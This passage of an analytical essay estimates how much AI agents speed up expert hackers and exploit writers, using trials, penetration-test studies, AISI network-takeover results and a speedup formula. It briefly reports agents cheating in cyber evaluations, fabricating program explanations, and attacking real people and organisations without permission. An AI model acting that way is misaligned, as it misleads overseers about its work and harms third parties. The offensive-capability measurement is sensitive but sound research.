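where b is the time spent briefing the agent on each target, k is the time spent checking its answer, and q is the share of targets for which it delivers a working exploit. If b and k add up to one hour and q is 5%, an exploit costs the specialist 20 hours, a speed factor of 10. If q is 0.4%, it costs 250 hours, which is slower than working by hand. METR's 2025 trial measured something like b and k for small pieces of code. It has no equivalent of q, because its developers knew in advance that each task could be done.

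### Agents on exercises that people had already tried

In RAND's trial of attack exercises, people with chatbots had up to eight hours, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

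Dividing eight hours by one doesn't give a reliable speedup, because eight hours was the limit and nobody knows how long the people who failed would have needed. They also weren't expert exploit writers. In at least one case, an agent built on what a different model had left behind on the target, so it needed less time than it would have from a fresh start. The study is good evidence that novices can now do things they couldn't do in 2025, but it has much less bearing on experts who could already solve the exercises.

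The study by Doria and colleagues comes closer to comparing AI with experts. They ran nine models five times on each of the two small programs that Basque and colleagues had given to human reverse engineers. They compared the models with the ten people who had the highest understanding rates on each program.

| | Program handling requests | Program storing encrypted files |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people, points out of 7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
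| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Average time, ten best people | 75.0 minutes | 46.6 minutes |
| Average time, GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 | 10.5 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The three strongest agents were 7.2 times as fast as the ten people on one program and 4.2 times as fast on the other. Some of the ten probably had AI help, because the ranking covered all 48 participants, each of whom had an AI assistant for one of the two programs. Doria and colleagues also can't rule out that the models saw the programs in training, because the programs were already public.

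These are the agents' running times and don't include human checking. If an analyst who needs 75 minutes by hand spends 15 minutes checking the agent's explanation, the speed factor is 5. If checking takes an hour, it is 1.25. The analyst needs to check because a weak agent can hand in a full explanation that it made up. This happened in about 70% of the seventeen runs that scored zero, where the agent had barely looked at the program. All of those runs came from models that anyone can download. Unlike people, the strongest agents never renamed or commented anything in the analysis tool as they worked, so an analyst who takes over from one starts with an unlabelled program.

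A model can match the best analysts at explaining a small program without being good at writing exploits. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20.

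### Professionals and agents on a live network

Both of those comparisons used small, artificial targets. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used a university's working computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. They also ran several agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one supervising model hands out work to others. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

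Each valid finding earned points for how difficult it was and how much damage it could do.

| | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The professionals worked separately from the agents, so the study doesn't measure how much ARTEMIS would have helped any of them, but its results allow a rough estimate. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings in about ten hours, while the better version of ARTEMIS submitted nine valid findings and two false ones. Lin and colleagues don't say how long an expert would need to check a submission, so the checking times here are assumptions.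 If each of the 11 submissions took an hour to check, the expert would get 0.82 valid findings per hour of checking, about 1.2 times the professionals' rate. If each took 15 minutes, the expert would get 4.7 times the professionals' rate. Both estimates leave out the time spent briefing ARTEMIS and treat all findings as equally useful.

ARTEMIS already included an automatic step that tried to reproduce each finding and reject the bad ones. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings.

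The professionals were better at some kinds of targets. Eight of them found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed because it had trouble using a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load its page. An expert with such an agent might therefore find more flaws, and a trial that only timed fixed tasks wouldn't measure that gain.

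Lin and colleagues took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once, so they think its main weakness was recognizing where a flaw might be, not exploiting it. They did only one run for each level of hint, and ARTEMIS sometimes failed with a detailed hint and succeeded with a vaguer one. Still, the results suggest that an expert who knows the target could help by supplying hints. The top-scoring professional had done a lot of groundwork on the network before the official start.

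A member of the research team watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. If an expert had to watch that closely, a 16-hour run would take 16 hours of the expert's time. In this trial, the people watching were computer science students with some security experience, so an organisation can give part of the supervision to cheaper staff.

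The study has limits that probably matter more for attackers than for penetration testers. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The study was also shorter than most penetration tests, which usually last one or two weeks. Lin and colleagues regard ten people as too few for statistical tests.

### A simulated network attack that would take people 20 hours

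In AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", an agent that already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to do this.

| Model and date of report | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
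| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | not given | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | not given |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The July results come from the joint assessment, which NIST, the US standards agency, also published. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 has no later result for this network.

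If an expert spent an hour on the agent whether or not it succeeded, and did the whole 20-hour job by hand when it failed, a success rate of 3 in 10 would cut the average time to 15 hours, and a rate of 6 in 10 would cut it to 9. But on a simulated network the expert can run ten attempts at once and keep whichever works. At a success rate of 3 in 10, at least one attempt would succeed about 97% of the time if the attempts were independent, and the expert would do very little of the work.

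On a real network, nine failed attempts could alert the defenders. AISI's network had no defenders, and the agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The exercise also covers a whole attack, so it only partly tests exploit writing.

### Why the length of a task is not a speedup

The 20-hour figure is one of several measurements that describe an agent by the length of the tasks it can do, which METR calls its time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of three hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

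Sean Peters applied this method to hacking in June 2025 and found that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes (Peters 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*). Many of his human times were based on how quickly the first team solved a contest problem. In the discussion under *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, he accepted that the first team's time is the fastest in a group, not a typical expert's, and that this could explain much of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

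Peters went on to found Lyptus Research, which redid the work with ten security professionals. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills, which should give times closer to those of real specialists. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study covered 291 tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when they could use two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A model's horizon can therefore depend heavily on its token budget, and the rise from six minutes to three hours is partly due to a change in method.

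AISI uses a stricter horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimated 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Task lengths came from timing experts on just over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, so the tests can't measure its limit.

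METR's note on the limits of time horizons warns against reading them as a speedup, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a task takes an expert T hours by hand. The expert spends c hours briefing an agent and checking its work, the agent succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the expert starts again by hand. Then

speed factor = T / (c + (1 − p)T) = 1 / (c/T + 1 − p)

| Agent's success rate | Briefing and checking take 10% of T | Briefing and checking take 50% of T |
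|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 98% | 8.3 | 1.9 |

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so it makes the expert at most twice as fast on them, even if briefing and checking take no time. This holds whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours. A longer horizon helps because the expert can hand over longer tasks and the agent is more reliable on shorter ones. The calculation ignores second attempts and any useful work from failed attempts, so the limit is too low when failures take little of the expert's time and are easy to spot.

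The formula also shows why the same agent can help an expert less than a competent professional. If briefing and checking take half an hour and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a professional who needs three hours by hand gets a speed factor of 2.7, while an expert who needs one hour gets 1.4. METR's note points out that top engineers would be faster than the people whose times it used, so a horizon measured against those people overstates how much of a top engineer's time an agent would replace.

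METR's researcher also expects that when agents improve enough to need half as many interventions, they will fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If each one takes twice as long, the expert spends as much time on them in total as before. The measurements are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

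Murray and colleagues estimated uplift from test scores by asking experts what each score would mean for attackers. That is a reasonable stopgap, but it uses expert judgement in place of the measured c that the formula requires.

### Accounts from laboratories' own security teams

Some companies and institutes describe what their own staff achieved with agents in case reports, each covering a single event without random assignment. The most useful question about each report is what it compares the AI with.

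| Account | Time and outcome with AI | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, a contest between AI and people run by Hack The Box, 2025 | Claude kept pace with the fastest team for about 17 minutes | The human teams' times in the same contest |
| Anthropic, a contest run by Airbnb, 2025 | Claude solved nearly half the challenges in under an hour | The contest's length of several days |
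| AISI, tests of Mythos Preview, 2026 | It found and exploited vulnerabilities without help | AISI's judgement that professionals would need days |

Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once in the Hack The Box contest, each on a different challenge, and thinks it could have gone faster with one copy for each of the 20 challenges. Anthropic, which sells Claude, concluded from the Airbnb result that models could make security experts a good deal more productive. That may well be right, but the contest timed Claude, not an expert who had to prepare the agents and check their answers, and nobody did the same challenges with and without Claude. The comparison with a contest lasting several days is especially loose, since a team that finished half the challenges on the first morning would look just as impressive.

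An exploit writer's account of a real project would be more direct evidence of how much AI speeds up experts if the writer logged hours and included failed targets. Suppose a specialist publishes an exploit, reports eight hours of work with an agent, and estimates that it would have taken 40 by hand. That suggests a speedup factor of 5. If the specialist also spent 24 hours on targets where the agent didn't help produce an exploit, the total is 32 hours and the factor falls to 1.25. But the 40-hour estimate may also leave out failed attempts. If the specialist used to spend 100 hours per exploit by hand, including failures, the factor is about 3.1.

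Exploit writers are also more likely to publish a quick success than two wasted weeks, and their memory of how long the work used to take is as fallible as a developer's. Even if every writer were honest, a few accounts could show that a large speedup is possible for somebody but not how common it is.

### Are the developer trials obsolete?

There is a good case that METR's first trial, run between February and June 2025, is too old to show how much current AI tools speed up expert hackers. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports the security company's own tests of finding flaws and writing exploits from start to finish. Leading models scored near zero on the hardest tasks until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. AISI reports that no model could do its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on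 73% of them a year later. The 16 developers in METR's trial, who took 19% longer with AI, were using tools that mostly couldn't do this work at all. Their result therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of tools that usually succeed at it.

METR's fixed-task pilot adds some evidence from people, who worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. They were doing machine-learning research, not hacking, but the result suggests that better agents save skilled people hours of work.

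The usual reply is that experts still have to check the output, know the target and cope with unreliable tools, and there is some evidence for each point. On the live network, between a fifth and half of ARTEMIS's submissions were false, whereas eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS also needed hints to find flaws that people had spotted. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an expert can't assume that an agent solved a problem in the way it was asked to. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine test had acted against real people and organisations without permission, and traced one attack to Anthropic's Mythos 5. An expert who is legally responsible for an agent's actions therefore has good reason to watch it.

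But that reply applies to less and less of the expert's time. The agents on the live network used models from 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, the part of the work where experts' knowledge of the target should matter most. Refusals and restricted access delay the spread of such abilities only briefly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

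The strength of the reply depends on the job. When an expert writes an exploit for a documented flaw, checking the result is quick, so c is small and the objection mostly holds. An expert with a capable agent should be several times as fast at this, and the +19% and −18% from METR's trials are poor guides to it. When an expert searches unfamiliar software, they have to sort real flaws from invented ones, and the speedup depends on how long that checking takes, which nobody has published. The developer trials are still a useful warning here, because METR's developers lost time to prompting, waiting and reviewing without noticing, and an expert running ten agents has more of all three to misjudge.
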